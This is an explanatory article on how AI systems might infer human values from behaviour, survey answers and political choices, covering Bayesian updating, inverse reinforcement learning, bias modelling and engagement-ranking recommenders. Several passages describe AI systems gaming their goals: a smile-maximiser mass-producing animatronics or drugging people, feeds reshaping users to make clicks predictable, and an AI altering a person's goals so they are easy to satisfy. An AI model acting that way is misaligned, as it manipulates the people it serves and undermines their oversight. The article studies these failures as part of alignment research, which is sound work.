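# How an AI could learn what people value from their behaviour, their answers and their political choices

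## What it means to treat human behaviour as evidence of values

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from evidence and acts under the remaining uncertainty, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed beforehand. The evidence is indirect, because buying things, answering questions, voting, protesting and moving house are not the same as caring about something. The central problem is how to infer what people care about from what they do, and how confident to be in the result.

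The idea has a fairly definite starting point. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, considered very capable agents that use reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Such an agent has the goal of collecting as much reward as it can. People do not share that goal, so Dewey expected the agent to work often at cross-purposes to them. He proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better, and each function in the pool is one hypothesis about what people want. The agent attaches a probability to every function, revises the probabilities as its history of observations and actions grows, and picks the action with the highest expected value across the whole pool:

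expected value of action a = Σ P(U | history) × U(outcome of a), added up over every U in the pool

Dewey attached the condition that the designers must supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function", and most of the difficulty lies in doing so.

### Why designers might not write the goal down

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, works through a proposal from 2001 by the researcher Bill Hibbard. Train a simple system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, then build a powerful system that acts to bring about as much recognised emotion as possible. The cheapest way to score well is to mass-produce small animatronic figures that smile. The designers could add a rule that only real humans count, and the system's best plan might then involve drugging them. A ban on drugs leaves direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres.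 Each patch closes one route and leaves the maximisation in place, because the goal still contains no information about most of what people care about. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

Soares looks to image recognition for a solution. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can train a recogniser on examples, and perhaps an AI could learn values the same way. This approach would share the weaknesses of trained recognisers, which Soares illustrates with an old parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks among trees. The tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness.

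In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms, which typically select content to maximise clicks, learn to change their users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. He proposes building machines on three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

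The uncertainty in the second principle changes the machine's conduct only when the machine can get more evidence about the objective, since asking, waiting and accepting correction then have some value. Otherwise, it could average over its hypotheses once and treat the average as a fixed goal, which brings back the original problem. Russell cites a result that a robot that is uncertain about the objective but can still learn has a non-negative incentive to let a person switch it off. This result is modest, because the incentive could be zero.

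### Values, preferences and rewards

Here, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake or would endorse on reflection. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice, and a stated preference is one that the person reports, in words or in a survey answer. A reward function gives each outcome or action a numerical score that represents what an agent wants, and "utility function" means nearly the same thing.

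Research on AI alignment often treats preferences as if they were values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a substitute for them. The first figure is uncertain, because pairs of annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values only about 75% of the time, and a statistic that discounts agreement by chance was 0.22, which is low. They agreed about 86% of the time on the question about preferences.

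Economists have proved that any set of preferences that obeys certain consistency axioms fits a utility function, so a researcher who accepts the axioms can justify going from choices to numbers without mentioning values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons. On that view, two people with different values and reasons can arrive at the same preference.

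Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example of how the same choice could reflect different values. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy, in which case a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

The paper proves that confusing means with ends can lead an assistant far from what a person wants. Its example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M, after which the agent returns to a long wait. The person wants the agent to cross the stepping stone and reach the goal as often as possible. Suppose the learner values the stepping stone at M/20 because people so often choose to go there. If M is 1,000 and the wait is about 1,000 steps, the learner estimates that the full circuit earns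 roughly 1 point a step and that standing on the stepping stone earns 50. The agent therefore stands there forever, which earns −1 a step by the person's measure, the worst result available. The example depends on a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a means that it can repeat at will. Many ordinary environments could have both features, though the theorem covers only this one.

A designer who understands the differences between these terms still has to decide what the AI should follow. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six options in 2020. For example, a smoker might tell a household assistant to buy cigarettes.

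- Instructions: the assistant does what the smoker literally said, and nothing in the words rules out buying ten thousand.
- Intentions: it does what the smoker meant, and buys one packet of the usual brand.
- Revealed preferences: it looks at past purchases and reorders every Friday without waiting for a request.
- Ideal preferences: it does what the smoker would want with full information and sound reasoning, which may be to quit.
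- Interests: it does what is objectively best for the smoker, and perhaps orders nicotine patches.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the person or the society defines that. The children in the flat now count, and so may the smoker's right to decide.

Revealed preferences are attractive because the data already exist. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and sometimes want others to suffer. They also scale down their wants to fit a life with few options, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Ideal preferences avoid some of these problems, but they need a correction that observation alone cannot supply. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept through a fair process, but the dispute over which target should guide an AI continues.

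### Bayes' rule for values

Whichever target the designer picks, the learner needs a rule for moving from evidence to hypotheses. The standard one is Bayes' rule. Write V for a hypothesis about what someone values and e for a piece of evidence:

P(V | e) ∝ P(e | V) × P(V)

P(V) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(e | V) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with those values would have produced that evidence. Multiplying the two for every hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives P(V | e), the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence.

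The rule is simpler when comparing two hypotheses. The odds of V₁ over V₂ after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, P(e | V₁) / P(e | V₂). A ratio of 10 is strong evidence for V₁, but a ratio of 1 means that the behaviour, however vivid, is equally likely under both hypotheses and so isn't evidence for either.

The term P(e | V) is the behavioural model, an assumption about how values give rise to choices, answers or votes. Every source of evidence about values depends on such a model. The learner cannot infer both the values and the model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour equally well.

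Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out the version that much of the field uses. They treat any human act as a choice c from a set of options C, and suppose that better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), added up over every option c′ in C

Here r is the reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks what is best by that function. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the learner finds out nothing. As β grows large, a single choice rules out every reward function that ranks some other option higher. The scheme applies to many kinds of behaviour. For example, a person who hits a robot's off button has chosen between stopping the robot and letting it carry on, so the robot can conclude that the rest of its plan was worse than doing nothing.

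The person usually doesn't list the options, C, so the learner has to guess them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when the learner guesses wrong. It starts with a shopper who picks a packet of peanuts while a robot is wrong about what else the shopper could have picked. Some errors do little damage. In the most extreme case, the robot interprets the choice as the worst possible one under the shopper's true reward function and moves strongly towards the opposite of what the shopper wants.

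β does not rescue the model from that kind of trouble. It allows for noise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that human departures from the best choice are systematic: people weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge small probabilities and settle for good enough.

People seem to infer one another's values roughly by Bayes' rule. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. A model that updates continuously by Bayes' rule matched the participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian models or models that sort agents into a few types. This supports the rule as a description of how people learn, but it doesn't show whether they start from the right model of behaviour. A machine that uses the rule could also start from the wrong one. According to a summary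 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI safety, value learning is unusual among alignment methods because it improves as AI becomes more capable. This seems right for the updating step. But if the model of behaviour, P(e | V), is wrong, a more capable learner may only reach the wrong answer faster and hold it with more confidence.

### A worker who stays in a disliked job

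Suppose a woman dislikes her job and has stayed in it for a year. A learner considers two hypotheses, equally likely at the start. Under "security", a steady wage is worth 3 points to her and enjoyable work 1. Under "enjoyment", the numbers swap. Her present job offers a steady wage and no enjoyment. With β = 1, Jeon's formula gives these results for three assumptions about what she could do instead:

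| Assumed alternative | P(stays), if security | P(stays), if enjoyment | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "security" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable job, unsteady wage | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 88% |
| Unemployment, with neither | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 57% |
| An equally dull, steady job | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50% |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. A learner that assumes an open labour market becomes fairly sure that she puts security first, while one that assumes unemployment learns almost nothing about her values, because nearly anyone would stay in her job.

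This difference can change what the learner does. Suppose it can place her in either the steady job or the enjoyable one, or ask her first, which loses half a point but gets a truthful answer. Asking is worth 2.5, because she then gets whichever job is worth 3 to her. At 88%, the steady job has an expected value of 2.76, so by Dewey's rule the learner places her there without asking. At 57%, the steady job is worth only 2.13, so asking is better.

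The first column should contain the alternative as she sees it, which may differ from the one that exists. Jäger, Roth and colleagues, in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), surveyed German employees and compared their expectations with administrative records of what happened to the pay of coworkers who had to leave the same firm. Workers whose wage would change by 10% if they had to switch employers expected a change of about 1%, and workers in low-paying firms underestimated what they could earn elsewhere. A learner that had the wage records but didn't know these beliefs would see people passing up better pay and conclude that they care little about pay.

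The researchers also ran an online experiment in which they told a randomly chosen group of workers what similar people earn. Each rise of 10 percentage points in the wage a worker expected elsewhere raised the stated probability of quitting by 2.6 points. The researchers caution that these are only intentions, stated at the end of a survey. The effect is also small enough that mistaken beliefs can explain only part of why people stay in their jobs.

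### Five sources of evidence and three questions

Observed behaviour is what people do in the course of their lives, and an AI learning from it must assume something about how closely people's choices match what they want. Consultation means asking people what they want, which works to the extent that they know and are willing to say. Empathy-based prediction means imagining a person's situation, including one they have never faced, and working out what they would want. Democratic outcomes, such as election results and laws, reflect what voters want but are also shaped by parties, voting rules and turnout. Reactions to authoritarian rule, from praise and silence to protest and emigration, come from people who did not choose their government and who may suffer for speaking honestly.

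Some of this evidence concerns individuals and some concerns whole societies, and drawing conclusions about one from the other takes extra steps. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which a system identifies the values relevant to a society, estimates how each member ranks them, and combines the rankings into one. The paper's own method estimates separate value systems for different groups instead of combining everyone's rankings, which preserves disagreements that a single ranking would hide.

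Three questions apply to all five sources, and one is who or what each source leaves out. Purchases leave out whatever people cannot afford, and surveys leave out people who never reply. Researchers often skip this question. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed did not say whose values the AI was supposed to follow.

A person's choices reflect biases, habits, impulses and constraints as well as intentions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) takes up what earlier work called the inversion problem, the task of separating intentions from these other influences. The likelihood ratio gives a quick test. If people with opposite values would have done the same thing under the same pressures, the ratio is close to 1, and collecting more of the same data will not help tell their values apart.

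The hardest question is whether the evidence shows what people would endorse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups. More precisely, the corrected answer is the one a person would give if they were free of bias and had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. According to the paper, the idea may not be well defined for real people, who are not perfectly rational minds trapped inside faulty psychology, and people and cultures will probably still disagree after all that reflection. The paper therefore counts an AI as aligned if it recognises what it does not know and chooses actions that work out acceptably however that uncertainty is resolved.

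## Inferring values from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technical method for working out what people want from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects the field with a similar method in economics, gives two reasons why Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem in 2000. A solution might help explain how people and animals learn, and it could supply a reward function for a machine that has to do the same task.

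Copying people's behaviour would be easier than inferring their values, but a copy is of little use in situations the demonstrator never faced. A record of a driver's steering covers only the roads they drove, but their wish to arrive soon and hit nothing also applies on unfamiliar roads. How accurate the inferred reward function must be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who only wants a machine to imitate a skill can accept a false reward function if it leads to good imitation. An AI that is supposed to act on people's values needs the true reward function.

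### From choices to a reward

The method needs a record of choices, the options the person had, and a behavioural model. It then finds the reward function that fits best. Suppose a canteen offers cake or fruit for dessert, and one customer takes cake 70% of the time. The usual behavioural model is the Boltzmann model, the formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to human acts in general:

P(a) ∝ exp(β r(a))

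Here β is again the person's reliability. With only two options, dividing one probability by the other gives

P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(β × [r(cake) − r(fruit)])

and taking logarithms gives the inferred reward gap:

r(cake) − r(fruit) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / β ≈ 0.85 / β

The choices don't reveal β. The customer might like cake much more than fruit and choose carelessly (β = 0.5, a gap of 1.7), or like it slightly more and choose with care (β = 2, a gap of 0.42). This is a fairly mild problem, because a wrong β multiplies every reward by the same number and so doesn't change their ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same holds for tasks with many steps. A wrong β matters when the learner has to weigh the rewards against something on a different scale, such as the customer's annoyance at being interrupted with a question.

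An AI can infer the size of the gap only because the customer chooses inconsistently. If the customer took cake every day, the AI could infer that they prefer cake, but not by how much.

Now suppose the customer sometimes grabs the cake on impulse and follows the Boltzmann model the rest of the time. If q is the share of impulsive days, then 0.7 = q + (1 − q) × P(cake on a calm day). With β = 1, different values of q give these results:

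| Share of impulsive days | P(cake) on a calm day | Inferred reward of cake minus fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| 20% | 0.63 | +0.51 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| 60% | 0.25 | −1.10 |

Every row fits the record perfectly. If the customer acts on impulse half the time, they prefer fruit, and a helpful canteen would put the fruit by the till. Watching more lunches doesn't show which row is right. After 1,000 lunches, the plain Boltzmann model estimates the gap at between about 0.71 and 0.98, so the learner is very confident in an answer that may have the wrong sign.

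The good fit isn't evidence for the plain model either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen fits a maximum-entropy model, a close relative of the Boltzmann model, under some reward function. If the model is wrong, the method still returns a specific reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

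Records of what the customer chose when required to order dessert the day before would help more. The plain model predicts cake 70% of the time, while the model with 50% impulsive days predicts 40%, assuming that nobody orders on impulse a day ahead. If the records show 40%, the learner knows that the customer chooses differently at the counter. To conclude that the customer really prefers fruit, it must also assume that the advance order reflects the customer's values better. Someone else could argue that the customer is too strict the day before and that the choice made when hungry is the better guide.

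Most behaviour takes many steps, so the model must also describe how people plan. The many-step Boltzmann model replaces r(a) with the reward of an action plus the best total reward available afterwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Another standard model, causal entropy maximisation, adds a bonus for keeping one's choices random. This captures some of the caution people show. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would spoil the faster plan.

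### One reward behind many kinds of behaviour

A canteen displays the options a diner can choose from, but for most behaviour the designer has to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues add a "grounding", which translates each option into robot behaviour that the reward function can score. The reward function scores only what the robot does, so the grounding links an instruction like "do not go over the water" to the routes that obey it.

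| Behaviour | What the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on display | Those routes |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have shown | Those routes |
| Pushing the robot aside | Every possible push | The robot's planned route, bent smoothly to include the push |
| Instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All the routes that obey it, equally likely |
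| Praise or scolding | Praise, scolding | For praise, what the robot did; for scolding, what the person expected it to do |
| The state of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past activity that could have led to that state |

The paper compares several kinds of feedback in a small simulated room with a rug. The unknown reward function has three parts: avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. Suppose a person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, and both routes end at the goal. This comparison rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it provides no information about the goal. A demonstration of the same route rules out more, because the person also passed up routes that never reach the goal. In the paper's experiments, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback early on, when the robot knew little, while comparisons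 were better later, for fine adjustments.

The last row of the table comes from work by Rohin Shah and colleagues in 2019. A robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a spotless carpet. The robot has never watched anyone cross the room, but the carpet would be unlikely to be spotless if people had been walking on it, so they have probably been avoiding it on purpose. The robot calculates this by taking the histories that could have led to the present state and computing how probable each one is under each reward function. Shoes in a neat row by the door are the same kind of evidence, because someone must have arranged them.

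This greatly increases the supply of evidence, because people have arranged so many of the things around them. But the robot also needs to know what would have happened without any effort. A carpet that arrived yesterday is spotless whether or not the household cares about keeping it clean. Everyone who uses a room also affects its state, so the neat shoes may show what one parent values and the children merely put up with.

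These kinds of evidence all concern the same reward function, so a robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known. If one impulse caused ten choices, for example, the robot would count the same fact ten times. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of the human could end up with a worse reward function than one a designer would have written by hand.

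### The Armstrong and Mindermann argument

All of this takes the behavioural model as given, because behaviour alone cannot reveal both the model and the values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the full description of what a person would do in every possible situation, including those that never arise, the policy, π. The person has a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The learner must split π into the right p and R, where p(R) = π. They make this task as easy as they can by assuming that the learner knows π perfectly, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

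Even so, every reward function remains possible. For any R at all, there is a planner that ignores R and simply produces π. Three extreme pairs fit any behaviour whatever:

- The person wants nothing, so R is zero everywhere, and the planner is a fixed list of what to do in each situation.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. R gives 1 point for the action they take in each situation and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the most points.
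- The person wants the reverse of what they do. R is the negative of the reward function just described, and the planner always picks the worst action.

The last pair is an instance of a general trick. If a planner and reward function fit someone's behaviour, so does the pair made by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and changing the planner so that it reverses the sign before it starts. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal competently from someone who wants the opposite and fails as thoroughly as possible. If an AI can't rule such pairs out, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

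When several theories fit the data, scientists normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits produces π, and this step is short, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three extreme pairs are only slightly longer than π, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing the signs also adds very little length, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme pairs, but a learner could still combine them by using one for half of all situations and another for the rest.

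Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to record how strong every bias is in every situation. An irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, for example, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a person's policy is itself enormously complex, and the shortest program for it might turn out to consist of that person's actual goals and flaws. But the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an AI cannot use simplicity to work out whether to promote an outcome or prevent it.

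The same argument seems to apply to physics, where one could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that physicists needn't care, because two theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for making predictions. But an AI has to act on the reward function it infers, and a reward function and its negative lead to opposite actions.

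Observing how a person's brain reaches a decision might help distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. Two opposite motives could explain her call. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she is probably behind. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether her estimate used the cards or Bob's manner. With a human brain, the observer would first need to know what its internal signals represent, which is another hard problem.

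### When the behavioural model is nearly right

In practice, designers already know a lot about human psychology, so it seems reasonable to hope that a roughly correct model of behaviour will produce roughly correct values. Skalse and Abate tested this hope mathematically.

Some ambiguity remains even when the model is exactly right. If a commuter takes a bus that is quiet half the time and crowded half the time, her choice shows how much she values the bus on average. That average could combine a strong dislike of crowds with a great love of quiet, or reflect no feeling about either. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, this kind of ambiguity does no harm while the AI works in the environment where it learned, but it can do harm elsewhere. If the commuter moves to a city where every bus is crowded, her earlier choices don't show whether she will want to take one.

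Observing people in varied circumstances helps an AI infer their values. The review of discrete choice reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, what the learner infers will transfer to new ones, even if part of the reward function stays unknown. But some situations never come up. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of its author, who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had the chance to show it. The paper proposes that an AI infer such values from a person's other values, which seems sensible, though it requires a model of how one value supports another.

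Errors in the behavioural model are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. A wrong β leaves the distance at 0. But any error in the discount factor or in the model of how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more, which the paper describes as very large. If the observed behaviour differs slightly from what the model would produce, as it will whenever the learner estimates it from a finite sample, the distance can come close to 1.

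A small error in the assumed discount factor can have a large effect on what the learner infers. Suppose a lender offers a person 90 points now in return for 100 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.90, the loan is worth zero to the person. At 0.89 it is worth 90 − 89 = +1, so the person tends to take it, and at 0.91 it is worth 90 − 91 = −1, so the person tends to refuse. If the person's factor is 0.89 but the learner believes it is 0.91, the learner has to explain the person's decision to take the loan through the reward function, and may conclude that the person enjoys being in debt.

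These worst-case results show that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values, but not how often this will happen. The loan example needs two large rewards that almost cancel. Saving, studying and exercise arguably have this form, though choosing a dessert mostly doesn't. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of the results by considering only certain kinds of reward function, provided that the true one is among them. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found experimentally in 2021 that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

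*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes, more reassuringly, that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about their own objective, the reward function inferred from them transfers about as well as the demonstrators themselves do. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the result assumes that a single nearby reward function explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, apart from random noise. A person who consistently plans badly may not satisfy that assumption.

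### Building known biases into the model

One response is to build what psychologists know into the planner. Researchers have done this for inconsistent discounting of the future, risk aversion and several other patterns.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) drops the standard assumption that people add up rewards over the whole future. It allows for people who look only a few steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. The method trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, then learns how to mix them in each situation. The data came from 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. In rounds not used for training, the method predicted people's next action correctly 64.7% of the time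 in the road-crossing task and 71.8% in the driving game, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method. The inferred foresight also correlated with how anxious or impulsive participants said they were, which suggests that it measures something real.

This is good evidence for the more realistic planner, but much weaker evidence about values. The reward function the new method found was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the gain came from the better model of how people plan. Predictive accuracy also cannot settle the question Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because a planner and reward function with both signs reversed would predict exactly the same actions.

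Even with a realistic model of how a person plans, a learner can misread their behaviour if it is wrong about what they knew. For example, a doctor may notice something at the bedside that never enters the patient's record, which makes a good treatment look like a mistake. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions appear optimal. This could show where a record is likely to be incomplete, but it can't by itself distinguish missing information from a real error, since both make the action look wrong. More generally, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's beliefs about the world, just as it only partly identifies the agent's rewards.

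People may also still be finding out what they like. Someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers will mislead a recommender that treats every early choice as a considered one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning. If the only assumption is that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can find out which action is best but is not guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function. If instead the person settles into Boltzmann behaviour, the observer can recover the rewards by counting how often the person takes each action. The results differ because, as in the canteen, a person who stops making mistakes also stops showing how much worse the alternatives are.

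Adding known biases to a model of a person's behaviour clearly improves its predictions, and can reduce errors in the inferred values if researchers add the right bias in the right amount. But researchers still need another way to determine which patterns of behaviour are biases. Psychologists can measure how much more a person eats when food is in sight, but they can't call the extra eating a mistake without some view of what the person really wants.

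### Learning the biases from tasks with known rewards

A learner could study behaviour in tasks with known goals instead of relying on hand-written descriptions of people's biases. If it sees how people act when they want X, it may recognise the same behaviour later and infer that they want X. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this by training a model to imitate the planner, the process that turns goals into actions, and then using the model to infer rewards from behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner.

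Their main experiments use a simulated robot arm, with up to 1,280 training tasks. For each task the network receives examples of behaviour and a sample of situations labelled with the correct reward. Some of the behaviour is very poor: the arm reaches straight for the wrong place, circles around a wrong place, or only gestures towards the goal when the task is to move an object there. From the gestures alone, the network inferred a reward function good enough to train an arm that covered about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true reward. Methods that assume competent behaviour made no progress. On the 2019 test, which uses a small grid world and six kinds of biased agent, the new method recovered nearly all of the available reward for each kind.

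A consistent bias therefore does no harm if the learner has seen examples of the biased behaviour labelled with the right answers. An arm that always reaches to the mirror image of its target is as informative as one that reaches for the target. The learner can even solve the reversed-sign problem, because the labels show which sign is correct.

The drawback is that the method needs labels, and many of them in hard tasks. With 80 training tasks and 100 labels for each, the inferred rewards in the object-moving task were almost useless. The method also needs people to behave the same way after training as they did during it. The demonstrators in these experiments were programs, with rewards that the researchers had written. With people, a researcher can set a known goal in a game and pay participants to pursue it, which should reveal a good deal about how far ahead they plan and how they handle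 odds. But they may not have the same habits when they choose a career or a partner, and nobody has a list of correct answers to train on for those choices.

### Adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake

The remaining step is to state openly the assumptions that behaviour can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They are claims about the reward function or the planner that no observation could establish, and they let a learner prefer some ways of splitting behaviour between the two over others. People seem to rely on such assumptions constantly. They judge one another to be irrational and often agree in those judgements, and by the paper's argument they can't have learned to do this from behaviour alone.

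*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of assumptions about what people value. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not good for them. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that a person would want to be rid of their unconscious prejudices. The first is so obvious that a programmer might build it in without noticing, but people could argue about the others.

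A few assumptions can make it much easier to infer values from behaviour. Assuming that people usually do better than the worst they could do is enough to exclude the reversed-sign pairs, and hardly anyone would object to it. In the canteen example, assuming that orders placed a day ahead reflect what the customer values gives an estimate of −0.41, where no estimate was possible before. But this assumption is much easier to dispute, and observing more lunches cannot show whether it is true. Asking the customer would not avoid the problem, because interpreting the answer also requires a behavioural model.

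Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of assumptions would be too complex to write by hand, so programmers would have to try some, see what the AI concluded, and revise them. During that time the AI would have partly wrong goals and would be learning more about how people behave, which is useful for manipulating them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one way this could go wrong. Suppose an AI can change what a person pursues, and gives a small probability to the idea that whatever the person pursues afterwards is what they truly value. If it can make the person very easy to satisfy, even that small probability may make the change look worthwhile.

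Gorman and Armstrong compare the dangers of different kinds of knowledge by simulating a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre and story, and five that exploit irrational habits, such as cliffhangers. The more closely these features match the user's preferences and habits, the more likely the user is to finish the video. Only a match with preferences benefits the user, and watching a poor match is worse than not watching, because the user could have done something else.

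| What the system knows at the start, and its aim | Videos watched to the end | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about the user; aims for finished videos | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| Everything about the user; aims for the video the user would like best | about 46% | about +3 |

Systems that began with partial knowledge of users and aimed to get them to finish videos also left them worse off. The system that knew only users' preferences did the least harm at first, and the one that knew only their irrational habits did the most. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowing people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowing their values. They say an AI should learn values directly rather than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour.

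The simulation gives this conclusion only limited support. The systems learned whatever they hadn't known by watching their users, and all of those that aimed for finished videos drifted towards the same result of about −2.4. Withholding knowledge of biases delayed the harm or reduced it for a while. The system that helped its users knew as much about their weaknesses as the most harmful one, and differed only in its aim. A theorem that Armstrong helped to prove also makes the advice to learn values directly hard to follow. Behaviour reveals values only when combined with assumptions about people's mistakes, so an AI that is to learn values without first learning biases would need evidence of those values other than behaviour.

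## Learning from clicks, ratings and facial reactions

Few of the systems people use every day try to separate people's values from their mistakes. Social media feeds and chatbots collect millions of reactions, and mostly treat a click, a heart or a thumbs-up as a sign that the person wants more of the same.

### How a feed turns clicks into a ranking

A recommender is a program that decides which posts or videos a person sees first. For each candidate it predicts how likely this user is to react in various ways, then combines the predictions into a score, typically a weighted sum:

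score = w₁ × P(reply) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(long view) + …

The company chooses the weights, and the probabilities come from a model trained on past behaviour. Suppose a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A post insulting the user's political party has a 10% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like, so it scores 1.05. A friend's holiday photo, with a 1% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like, scores 0.3, so it appears below the insult in the feed. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, an angry reply adds as many points as a grateful one.

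A user's feed may be angry because of the algorithm or because the user follows angry people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter designed to separate these two causes. At the time, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

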